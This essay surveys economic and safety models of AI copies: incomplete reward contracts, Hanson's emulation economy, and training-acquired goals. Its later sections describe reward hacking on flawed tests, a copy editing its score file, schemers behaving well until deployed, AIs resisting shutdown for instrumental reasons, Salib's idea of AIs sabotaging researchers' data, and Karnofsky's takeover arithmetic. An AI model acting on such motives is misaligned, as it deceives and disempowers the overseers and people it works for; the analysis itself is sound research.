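The examples so far take the definition of profit for granted. Profit is easy to define in a one-round market with no costs, but a real owner who says "maximise profit" has not specified the period over which to count it, how much risk to take, or which methods are unacceptable.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to incomplete contracts, a comparison Hadfield and Koh later drew on. It attributes misalignment to the difference between the reward specified for an AI system and what the system's designer, its user and others affected by it value.

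The ideal would be what *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a complete contingent contract, with a clause for every possible case. In practice, closing one gap in a contract tends to open another. Suppose an owner rewards an agent for this year's profit. Skipping maintenance that costs 10 raises this year's profit by 10, even if it leads to a breakdown that costs 40 next year. The owner could reward five years' profit instead, but the agent could then ignore costs that fall in the sixth. She could add a rule about maintenance, but the agent could cut staff training instead.

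Incomplete contracts between people usually work, largely because law, custom and a sense of what a reasonable employer would want fill the gaps. A plant manager whose contract says nothing about bribing inspectors still knows that the owner did not mean to allow it. An AI agent that takes its instructions literally does not use this context. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that can, by connecting a particular instruction to the norms and institutions around it.

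An agent that is loyal to its owner can harm other people when the law has gaps. Suppose a plant can save 5 by dumping its waste in a river, the fine is 20, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected fine is 2, so dumping adds 3 to expected profit. Dumping may also cost the people downstream 50, but the firm's accounts don't include that loss. An agent with no goal except profit would therefore dump the waste. Some human managers reason this way too, but conscience or fear of prison holds others back.

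Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they have invested, creates a similar gap. Suppose a firm has 100 of its shareholders' money and a large loan. Its agent finds a bet that is equally likely to gain 150 or lose 300. The shareholders would either gain 150 or lose 100, an average gain of 25. The lenders would bear the other 200 of the loss, which costs them 100 on average. The bet loses 75 on average overall, but an agent that maximises the shareholders' return will take it.

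Lenders and lawmakers respond to these problems with loan conditions, inspections and higher fines, but they designed those remedies for managers who find loopholes at human speed. A firm with thousands of capable copies could search every contract and regulation that binds it for loopholes, and exploit them before anyone amends the rules. The same instruction to maximise profit may therefore do more harm as the copies become more capable, even if their loyalty to the owner doesn't change.

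The owner may also have little reason to write a better instruction. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control. An owner who tells an agent to make $1 million, without asking how, could keep the money if all goes well and plead ignorance if the agent causes harm. A competitor who forbids harmful methods gives up some profit and gains little legal protection.

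## AI copies as workers with wages, reputations and careers

Human employees want things for themselves, so pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal motivate them to do much of what their contracts don't specify. Some models of large AI populations assume that each copy also has a self-regarding goal, such as its own pay or survival, and serves its principal to achieve it.

The most detailed version is *The Age of Em* (2016) by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. It describes an economy run by brain emulations, or ems, which engineers would make by scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Hanson assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to change them much, so ems keep the habits and motives of the people they were copied from. They want to live, earn and have friends.

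Hanson thought ems would arrive long before other kinds of human-level AI. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he estimated that the other kinds would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than that without brain emulation, so the book is now more useful for its economics than its timetable.

### Why free copying lowers wages

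*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) explains wages using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow money to buy its own hardware, if wages are high enough to repay the loan.

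Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and a copy needs $1 an hour for hardware, electricity and a tolerable life. The first copy earns $99 an hour more than it needs, so a lender will finance it. Each further copy adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the wage, but copying stays profitable until the wage falls to about $1 an hour.

Even if most lawyers refuse to copy themselves, one willing lawyer can supply the whole market. Hanson concludes that the wage falls to near the lowest that any willing lawyer will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their work, and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of one person.

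Training adds something to the wage. In the io9 interview, Hanson gives a formula with three parts:

wage = cost of running a copy + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever it takes to get a second em to compete

If training a lawyer costs $200,000 and each copy works for 2,000 hours, training adds $100 to the cost of an hour's work with one copy, $1 with 100 copies, and one cent with 10,000. Without the last part of the formula, the wage with 10,000 copies is $1.01, and a human lawyer who needs $10 an hour for food and rent can't compete.

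Copying also removes most of the extra pay for talent, since the best surgeon is as easy to copy as the worst. In a passage from the book quoted on the economics blog Econlib, Hanson expects ems to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers will no longer cost much more than janitors. He adds that wages will be low only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. He estimates that once scans of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

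Minimum wage laws could keep pay from falling in one place, but Hanson expects such places to lose business to other places. The higher the minimum wage, the more a firm would save by running hidden copies.

Restrepo's model assumes that AI has no goals of its own and gives nearly the same wage, so the wage is low because copying is cheap, not because of the copies' motives. Those motives do affect who decides to make another copy, who receives the pay, and how well the copies work unsupervised.

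### Training, careers and loyalty among ems

In Hanson's model, employers train one em and then copy it many times. They want trainees to vary a lot, so that they can copy the best one, but they want workers to vary little. Ems are most productive at 50 or older, counted in years of their own experience. After a few centuries of experience, their minds become too inflexible to compete, and they retire to slow hardware, which costs very little. An em can get a good idea of its own future by watching older copies in the same job.

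However, short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three times as much hardware per working hour as a spur that works for eight hours and then ends. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learn on the job is lost.

A spur has no career to protect, so Hanson explains its motivation to work hard largely through the clan, which is the set of all copies of one original person. He expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families. Clans would borrow money, accept liability and negotiate pay for their members, and they would discourage members from competing with each other. If one copy of "John" does a bad job, every John's reputation suffers, so a spur that cares about the other Johns has a reason to work well even in its last hour.

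It is less clear that loyalty can keep wages above the cost of running a copy. In a discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a contract under which a clan pays for its members' training and takes a fraction of their wages, so that no member can accept a job at bare subsistence. A reader objects that a copy facing deletion has nothing to lose by working for less, and that one defector is enough to undercut the others, because it can be copied too. Hanson replies that clans without such contracts can't recover the cost of training and go bankrupt. That explains why a clan would need the contract, but not how it could enforce it against a member with nothing to lose.

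### Caplan's objections and Hanson's replies

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, published ten objections to the book on Econlib in June 2016. He calls its forecast of an economy that doubles every month the book's "single craziest claim". In the objection most relevant to this section, he asks why makers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people wouldn't pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. In a postscript he adds that ems would be "heavily selected for docility" and would pose no serious threat to mankind.

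Caplan (2016) set out the reasoning a month later. Most people won't regard ems as human, so the law won't either. Humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and without moral or legal barriers they will follow their own interests. Slavery works badly when an owner doesn't know what a worker can do, because a quota set too high leads to a lot of pointless punishment. An owner of ems can avoid this by running a few dozen copies under extreme pressure, seeing what they achieve, and demanding the same from the rest. In another post, Econlib (2016), Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable, since the owner spends nothing on frightening them into obedience.

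Hanson replied several times on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he grants that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but argues that workers have already varied a good deal. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Hanson also argues that fear suits only routine, physical work, and that threats of pain do not drive the world's most productive people. Caplan answered in another Econlib post (2016) that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built the bomb quickly even though they could not quit.

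In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that he found no data on docility among slaves, but that research on hiring puts little emphasis on it. In personality research, docility is most strongly associated with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. He adds that the first people to volunteer for scanning would not expect to become slaves. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of the post's historical statements are wrong and others contestable.

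Hanson's better argument that slavery would earn owners little comes from his own wage theory. An owner's profit is what the slave's work would earn minus what the slave costs to keep. If the wage is $1.01 an hour and the running cost is $1, the profit is one cent an hour, and the cost of a little supervision would use it up. Caplan could reply that docile workers need hardly any supervision, but Peter McCluskey, a reader of his blog, doubted that owners would be so well informed. An em running a thousand times faster than a human lives through about three years between daily inspections.

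The two economists partly agree about selection. In Hanson's model the wage falls to the least that any willing em will accept, and an em that needs little leisure and never complains will accept less than others. The model therefore selects for the humble workaholics Caplan describes, and the two disagree about how far this selection goes. According to *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged 80% of the content wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same marks, and half of that came from Caplan's view that ems would be literally robot-like.

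Caplan's argument is stronger for AI systems than for ems, because a developer can shape a model's behavior through training, while someone choosing among human brains has to take whole personalities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the similar possibility that makers would select AI minds that like conditions close to slavery, according to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to his book.

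### Career concerns

Employees often work harder than their contracts require because good results now bring better offers later. The economist Bengt Holmström turned this idea, known as career concerns, into a model. A worker's result depends on ability, effort and luck:

result = ability + effort + luck

Employers see the result but none of its three parts, and they pay what they expect the next result to be worth.

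Suppose employers are as unsure about the worker's ability as they are about luck. After seeing a result, they move their estimate of the worker's ability halfway towards it. One extra unit of effort raises the result by 1, the estimate by 0.5 and the next payment by 0.5. The worker will therefore keep adding effort until the burden of one more unit exceeds 0.5, even though no contract rewards effort. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't make the worker look more able. But a worker who slacked off would look less able, so the effort continues. The incentive weakens as employers become surer of the worker's ability, and it disappears on the last job.

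Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, apply this to AI agents. A client sees neither an agent's ability nor the effort it puts in, which here means mostly computing power, so payment can depend only on results. An agent's reputation is what clients believe about its ability after seeing its record of results, reviews, test scores and certificates. Because an agent can run as many copies, it can hold many jobs in the same period, and it chooses its actions to maximise

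the sum over all periods t of δᵗ × (payments from all jobs − costs)

where δ, a number below 1, is how much a payment one period later is worth today. An agent like this may take a badly paid job because the experience will raise later earnings. It may also cheat where cheating is hard to see. When clients pay by the token, for example, it can earn more by giving needlessly long answers.

Holding many jobs changes the strength of the incentive. In the invented example above, if nine copies share one reputation and do one job each, clients average nine results with their earlier belief, so each result counts for one tenth of the new estimate. But that estimate sets the payment for all nine of the next jobs.

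| Who does the job | Later pay gained from one more unit of effort |
|---|---|
| One worker with one job | 0.5 |
| One of nine copies, if it values all nine payments | 0.9 |
| One of nine copies, if it values only its own payment | 0.1 |

A shared reputation makes copies work harder if each cares about what the others earn. If each cares only about its own pay, it does better by letting the others do the work, because most of the benefit of its effort goes to them. Hanson's clans need loyalty for the same reason.

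Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiment, although researchers have begun to study simulated AI labour markets. They also leave some doubt about whose career they are describing. They note that an agent might be trained to maximise profit for the company that made it, in which case the company has the reputation to protect and the copies may want nothing for themselves.

### Kolt's objection

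In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that pay and promotion can motivate AI agents at all. He points out that a bonus works by appealing to self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack.

A developer might be able to build self-interest into an agent, but Kolt thinks this could make matters worse. A flight-booking agent with no use for money would choose a $300 ticket over an identical one at $340. If the agent wanted its own income and the airline selling the $340 ticket paid a $20 commission, it would have a reason to book that ticket and cost its client an extra $40. The developer would have created a conflict of interest in order to manage it with incentives. Kolt takes this point from Matthew Oliver, who observes that agency law exists to solve such conflicts.

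Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motive, but a customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case usually lacks competence, and paying it more won't help.

This is a strong objection to giving AI agents self-interest on purpose. It doesn't apply to ems, which inherit their self-interest from the brains they copy. Training could also give AI systems interests that nobody intended, such as wanting to be deployed. A principal would then face the conflict anyway, and rewards might be one way to manage it.

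### Wages, bargaining and control

If copies are workers, people who live on wages do badly, though perhaps not at first. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models computers that initially make human workers more productive and raise their pay, and later replace them. Human wages eventually fall toward the cost of running a copy, which may be far below what a person needs to live. Caplan, who agrees with Hanson at least on this, reported on Econlib in 2011 that both of them expected human and robot wages to fall to subsistence, while humans would go on consuming far more than that.

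Humans could do so by owning things. Hanson expects the share of income paid as wages to rise, while the growth models expect labour's share to shrink, mainly because he counts the copies as labour. In the earlier example with one person and nine copies, the copies earned 2.79 out of an output of 4.64. If competition has pushed their pay down to the rent on their hardware, they pass all 2.79 on to whoever owns the chips and power stations. Paying the copies therefore takes little from the people who own that hardware and doesn't help other people.

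Copies could earn more by bargaining together. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies might control prices by deciding centrally how many copies to make. Suppose the hourly wage for some job is $21 minus $1 for every 50 copies doing it, and a copy costs $1 an hour to run. If copying is unrestricted, 1,000 copies work and each earns $1 an hour, which only covers its running cost. If the family stopped at 500 copies, each would earn $11 an hour, leaving the family a total of $5,000 an hour after running costs.

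Copies would also gain the power to strike as human workers lose it. In the same example, a strike by the nine copies would cut output by nearly four fifths. An owner who holds the weights could start fresh copies, but they might well join the strike, since they have the same dispositions. Replacing the strikers with a rival company's model would probably work better. The copies would also need a legal right to own what they won in order to keep it.

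This assumption appeals to a principal worried about control because the principal doesn't need to know everything a copy wants. If copies value future pay and expect to lose some of it for bad conduct, the principal can keep them honest by refusing to rehire those that cheat.

However, reputation does less to keep agents honest when wages are low. Suppose an agent wants only money, earns $1.01 an hour, costs $1 an hour to run and expects 10,000 more hours of work. Its reputation is worth $100, so it would accept a bribe of $200. At a wage of $2, its reputation would be worth $10,000 and it would refuse the same bribe. A principal who wants reputation to keep agents honest therefore has to pay them more than competition requires, or hire from a clan that keeps wages up. Even an em on the lowest wage has a lot to lose, because ems also want to go on living.

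Workers with interests of their own might also take what humans own, which is Caplan's tenth objection. Fast ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a hundred generations would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. In a later summary on Econlib, Caplan expects humans to stay in charge if AIs are robot-like, and terrible conflict if they are like people. Hanson counters that ems would rely on the same laws and banks as humans, so expropriating humans would endanger their own savings. He calls this a "reasonable hope", and says he can tell us little about what happens after the first year or two.

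## AI copies with goals acquired in training

In the models discussed so far, copies get their goals from an owner's instructions or, in the case of ems, from a human brain. AI safety researchers more often assume that copies get their goals from training. A copy instructed to "maximise profit" then learns what its owner wants, but may or may not care about it. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they all start with the same goals from training.

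Training can instil the wrong goal even when the AI performs perfectly during training. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a small neural network that researchers trained to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese and headed for the corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned the same reward, so the researchers could not tell from the training scores which one the network had learned to do.

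### How training selects motives

In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the AI's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses what it calls the behavioral selection model to work out which goals this process favours. The model treats an AI as a bundle of motives that compete to control its actions. When an action scores well, training strengthens the motives that led to it, so they gain influence over the AI's behaviour.

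The process resembles the way a gambler updates odds. For two competing motives, a simplified version is

odds after training = odds before training × aⁿ

where n is the number of training tasks on which the motives lead to different behaviour, and a is the advantage that one of them gains on each such task.

Suppose a coding model starts with two motives, to do what the user wants and to pass every test, and the first has 99 times as much influence as the second. On most tasks, both motives lead to the same program. On a few, one of the tests is wrong, and only a program written to pass every test gets full marks. If each of these flawed tasks multiplies the relative influence of the test-passing motive by 1.1, the motive to do what the user wants still has about 38 times as much influence after ten of them. The two are about equal after 48, and after 100 the test-passing motive has about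 139 times as much influence as the other.

Which motive a model acquires depends on the starting odds and the amount of training. It also depends on luck, because training can't reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries. Several quite different motives can lead to the same behaviour on every training task, in which case n is zero and the odds between them never change.

### Five motives in one coding task

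Suppose an AI copy has to repair a payroll program and gets one point for each of ten automated tests the program passes. One test expects a wrong answer. An honest repair scores 9, and a repair that also writes that answer into the program scores 10. A capable copy with any of the following five motives would choose the second repair.

A copy might want a high reward on the episode, where an episode is the set of actions that share one score. Such a copy cares about getting a score of 10 for this repair and about nothing that happens after scoring. Copies that work on the repair together and receive a joint score are allies, because their actions all count towards the same score. A copy that checks the repair afterwards for a separate score is not an ally, even if it has the same weights.

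A more selfish version wants a high return on the single action it is taking now. The return is the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. Suppose the copy plans, writes and submits its repair, and γ is 0.5. A showy plan earns 3 points at once and leads to a final score of 4, so its return is 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4. A careful plan earns 1 point at once and leads to a final score of 10, so its return is 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5. The copy chooses the showy plan, although the careful one earns more points in total, 11 against 7. Developers of language models usually give a single score at the end, and in that case the two kinds of reward-seeker do the same work. They still differ in their allies, because a copy that seeks only the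 return on its current action has no allies.

The copy might instead want influence through deployment, meaning that its own way of behaving survives training and is in control when the company puts the model to work. It aims for the 10 because high scores usually help it achieve this. It looks ahead to the end of that deployment. Its allies are probably the other copies of the same model, since the company will keep or withdraw them together.

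A schemer wants something it can get only later, such as a world full of paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal. It reasons that a score of 10 will help it get deployed, that deployment will give it power, and that it can use that power to make paperclips. Any copy or later model that wants the same paperclips is an ally.

Finally, the copy may have no overall aim, only separate habits such as "make failing tests pass" and "write comments that reviewers like". Together these habits also produce a 10. They have no common time horizon and don't lead to lasting alliances.

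The motives lead to different actions when circumstances change. Suppose the copy discovers that it can edit the file that supplies its training score, and that the company will notice the next morning and retrain the model.

| Motive | How far it looks ahead | Allies | Would it edit the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | To the end of the task | Actions that share the score | Yes |
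| Return on the action | To the end of the task, with later rewards discounted | None | Yes, if that action gets the credit |
| Influence through deployment | To the end of deployment | Probably copies of the same model | No |
| Scheming for a later goal | Years or decades | Anything that shares the goal | Probably not |
| Patchwork of habits | Varies by habit | None in particular | Only if a habit happens to lead there |

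Redwood Research groups the motives in the first three rows as fitness-seekers, because an AI with any of them aims at being selected or at something very close to it. It doesn't expect real systems to fit neatly into one row. An AI might mostly want reward but also care slightly about some distant goal, and that goal could start to matter once the AI is confident that nobody is training it any more.

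### Which motives are most likely

All five motives earn the same score in training, so predicting which one an AI will have depends on other considerations. One argument is that fitness-seekers are more likely than schemers. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, such as "I want a high score only because it will get me paperclips". That step never changes what the AI does in training, so it may disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants the score. An opposing argument is that schemers are more likely because there are many possible long-term goals, nearly all of which would lead a clever AI to score well in training, but only a few ways to want reward.

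Habits are faster than a general motive because they require no reasoning about scores. But when training moves on to an unfamiliar kind of task, the model has no habit for it yet, so a motive that applies to every task will do better and gain influence. If developers use only a few scoring methods, however, a few habits may be enough.

The motive that developers usually intend, doing what the user wants, scores only 9 in the payroll example. Training works against this motive wherever the scoring is flawed. To prevent this, developers can correct the tests or tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer conflicts with following instructions. The intended motive may also start with a large lead, as in the odds example, because a company describes it to the model at length.

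Companies select among models again when they choose which to release. Reward-seekers tend to be easy to detect at this stage, since they will take a high score even when the consequences arrive a day later. If a company keeps retraining until it sees no more bad behaviour, it may end up with an honest model, or with one that seeks influence or a later goal and therefore behaves well while its behaviour affects whether it is retrained or released. Redwood Research considers the second outcome a serious possibility, especially when companies are racing each other.

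The behavioral selection model leaves out factors that may prove decisive. A capable AI might revise its goals after reflecting on them, as people sometimes do after reading philosophy. Chance events early in training might also give an AI a goal that later training never removes. The model is more useful for showing which motives are consistent with the training scores than for predicting which one an AI will end up with.

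### The AI 2027 goals forecast

Kokotajlo wrote his forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast concerns Agent-3, an imaginary AI that can do everything a human research engineer does. About 200,000 copies work inside the company that made it, rather like a firm within the firm. Three of the scenario's authors estimated how likely each of several kinds of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour.

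| Kind of goal | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company's written specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, or are useful for almost any goal | 50% | 80% | 50% |
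| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once. The authors call themselves extremely uncertain, and their estimates for reward, the central case for many safety researchers, range from 5% to 50%. The main argument for reward as a goal is that the best way for a clever AI to get reinforced is to try to get reinforced. The main argument against it is that human brains also learn by reinforcement, but apart from drug addicts and a few committed egoists, people mostly come to care about other things, such as their children, their reputation or their work.

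All three gave at least 80% probability to what the forecast calls an if-else compromise, in which the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Agent-3 might follow the written specification whenever it clearly forbids or requires something, and otherwise do whatever earns reward. The forecast compares this to a person who thinks of himself as an altruist and spends nearly all his time on his career, but would still wade into a pond to save a drowning child. An economist watching 200,000 copies at work could easily mistake them for loyal employees, because the cases that reveal the other goal might be rare.

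The forecast also describes how training could give an AI the wrong goals. A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and further training then fixes one, usually a helpful and honest assistant. Later training rewards results on long, difficult tasks, which gradually changes that character. Its standard of honesty might loosen to allow convenient wording. An assistant that gathers information and resources in order to be helpful may gradually come to want them for their own sake. In the scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of its specification, while its successor, Agent-4, mostly pursues things that were correlated with reward during training.

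### Why many goals favour power and survival

We may be able to predict some of a copy's behaviour even if we can't tell which goal it has. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that certain things are useful for almost any goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire money, information and computing power, which would help with either goal.

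In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) states the idea mathematically. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. To represent our ignorance about its goals, he gives it a random set of values. This random choice favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of values except indifference between all outcomes. The agent then picks the lottery that gives it the highest value on average.

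Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. If someone shuts the agent down, each has a probability of one third. If it survives, it can raise any one of them to one half, which leaves one quarter for each of the others. An agent that values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0 can expect 0.5 if it is shut down, and

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

if it survives. An agent with different values would raise a different outcome, but it would also gain. This agent would even accept a risk of up to 20% of ending up with C, its worst outcome, in order to survive, because 80% of 0.625 is 0.5.

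Tarsney compares positions in four ways, which give results of different strength.

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | An agent with random goals is |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends the range of Y in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, once we swap some outcomes' labels | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
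| X extends the range of Y in every direction, once we swap some outcomes' labels | More likely to choose X than Y |

Swapping labels lets us compare the amount of choice in two positions that lead to different outcomes. Someone who can choose between tea and coffee has as much choice, in this sense, as someone who can choose between beer and wine.

Survival usually passes the test in the first row and often passes the one in the second. A living agent can normally do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it were dead, and it also has other options.

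But many real choices trade one kind of power for another, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict them all. In the example with three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two at 50% each. Another lets it raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that is happy with anything except C prefers the first position, which gives it a 100% chance of satisfaction instead of 80%. An agent that is happy only with A prefers the second, which gives it 60% instead of 50%. We can't say which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

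The theory makes much firmer predictions when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve with that power. It predicts rather little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face many rivals and seeking power is risky. A million copies that share a goal might together have a chance of near-absolute power that no single copy would have, while a million rivals would keep each other in check.

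### Thorstad's objections

Tarsney uses random values to represent ignorance about AI systems' goals, and doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks the wider argument relies far too heavily on this ignorance. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help AI systems achieve many different goals, that AI systems with many different goals would therefore seek power, and that they would seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. The fear of an AI takeover depends on the third claim, but most arguments support only the first.

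Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful and still not want it at humanity's expense.

The usual reply is that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't have such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He also thinks the best-known examples of wrong goals come from very simple systems. In one, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them long after it had enough. Any modern language model can explain why that is a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer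 faster, it answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

This last piece of evidence is weak, because a schemer or a reward-seeker would understand the question equally well and give the same answer. The copy in the payroll example fully understands what the user wants, but training has rewarded it for doing something else.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematics is stronger. He criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, the theorem is that for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown leads to no other situation, so most agents would avoid it. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than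 the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents would go there and stay. If they would, the danger has an easy remedy. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting options doesn't tell us what an agent will do.

He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by swapping their values around, because neither upbringing nor training produces values at random. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was probably never close to having those numbers reversed.

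The Dreamland problem affects only some of Tarsney's results. His two comparisons that swap labels seem open to it, because they too treat a choice between sheep as equal to a choice between futures. The other two do not, since an agent that stays in the world can still go to Dreamland later if it wants to. The case for survival as a useful means therefore looks fairly solid. How much power an AI would take, and from whom, depends on what training has taught it to want. For example, a copy that cares only about its score for the next ten minutes has little reason to seek power on a large scale.

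### Salib on fear of successors

Lists of things useful for almost any goal usually include self-improvement. An AI that wants to make paperclips could make more if it were more capable, so it should improve itself if it can, and the improved version should do the same. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable AI as people have. He calls the original AI1 and the improved version AI2.

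Suppose humans train AI1 to make paperclips, and AI1 acquires the goal of bending metal because that was how it earned its rewards. It then trains AI2 with the same scoring system. AI2 discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and it acquires the goal of casting. AI2 is an improvement by the humans' standard but a disaster by AI1's, since AI2 will use all the metal for casting and may get rid of AI1 to prevent interference. AI1 can't simply transfer its own goal to AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that AI1 doesn't know how to read.

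Salib points out that exact copies, though apparently safer to make, would be competitors if they had a self-regarding goal, such as "maximise the metal that AI1 bends". He expects such goals to be common, because training normally rewards an AI only for what that AI does.

The maze experiment is a reason for some caution about that last step. AI1 had made every paperclip that earned it a reward in training. The goals "that I make paperclips" and "that paperclips exist" would therefore have earned the same scores, just as seeking the cheese and seeking the corner did in the maze, so AI1 might have learned either one.

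Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: seeing the danger of a misaligned successor, building a better AI, and aligning that better AI with themselves. He thinks they will come in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can grasp the danger, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would then see the danger and decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment is easier than he thinks, people would probably solve it soon too.

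AI systems may not get what they want, since companies can keep building better models regardless. Salib suggests that AI systems might coordinate to prevent this, for instance by putting errors into researchers' data and code. That would slow a dangerous technology, but it would also mean AI systems were already sabotaging the people they worked for.

Salib's argument also depends on AI systems caring about what happens after they are gone. A copy that wants reward on the episode will help build its replacement if the work scores well. One that wants influence through deployment has more reason to object, because a better model will take its place. A schemer with an impersonal goal would object only if its replacement didn't share that goal. Salib's argument for slower progress therefore applies best to AI systems whose motives are most dangerous in other ways, and hardly at all to ordinary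 reward-seekers.

### Productive workers and hostile populations

The copies' short-sighted motives are economically useful up to a point. A population of reward-seekers works hard, asks for no wages and leaves the income with its owner, much like the inputs without goals in most growth models. But the quality of its work can be lower than it appears. Suppose the copies complete 1,000 coding tasks worth 10 each, and the tests for 50 of them are flawed. The copies pass every test, so the company records an output of 10,000. If the 50 flawed programs are worthless and each causes damage of 40, the true value is 950 × 10 − 50 × 40 = 7,500. Using more copies doesn't help, because they all take the same shortcuts.

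Short-sightedness also limits the danger, because an AI can hardly take over the world with a single action or while fixing a payroll program. But this protection depends on what the AI regards as one episode. If a company scores a copy on a year's work, the copy might score highest by seizing control of the scoring system, and it would have a year to do it.

Many copies with one long-term goal are the classic case of an AI takeover. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who directed AI strategy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that such a population wouldn't need to be cleverer than people. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* rests mainly on numbers. It assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The hardware used for training could then run copies for

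10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

in total, or about 300 million years of work. A company that had just finished training its model could run some 300 million copies for a year on the same machines. If they all wanted to disempower humanity, Karnofsky concludes, we would face "a civilization-level problem", even if each copy had no more than human skills. They could plan together, move their operations to sites that people couldn't easily reach, and use their earnings to make more copies.

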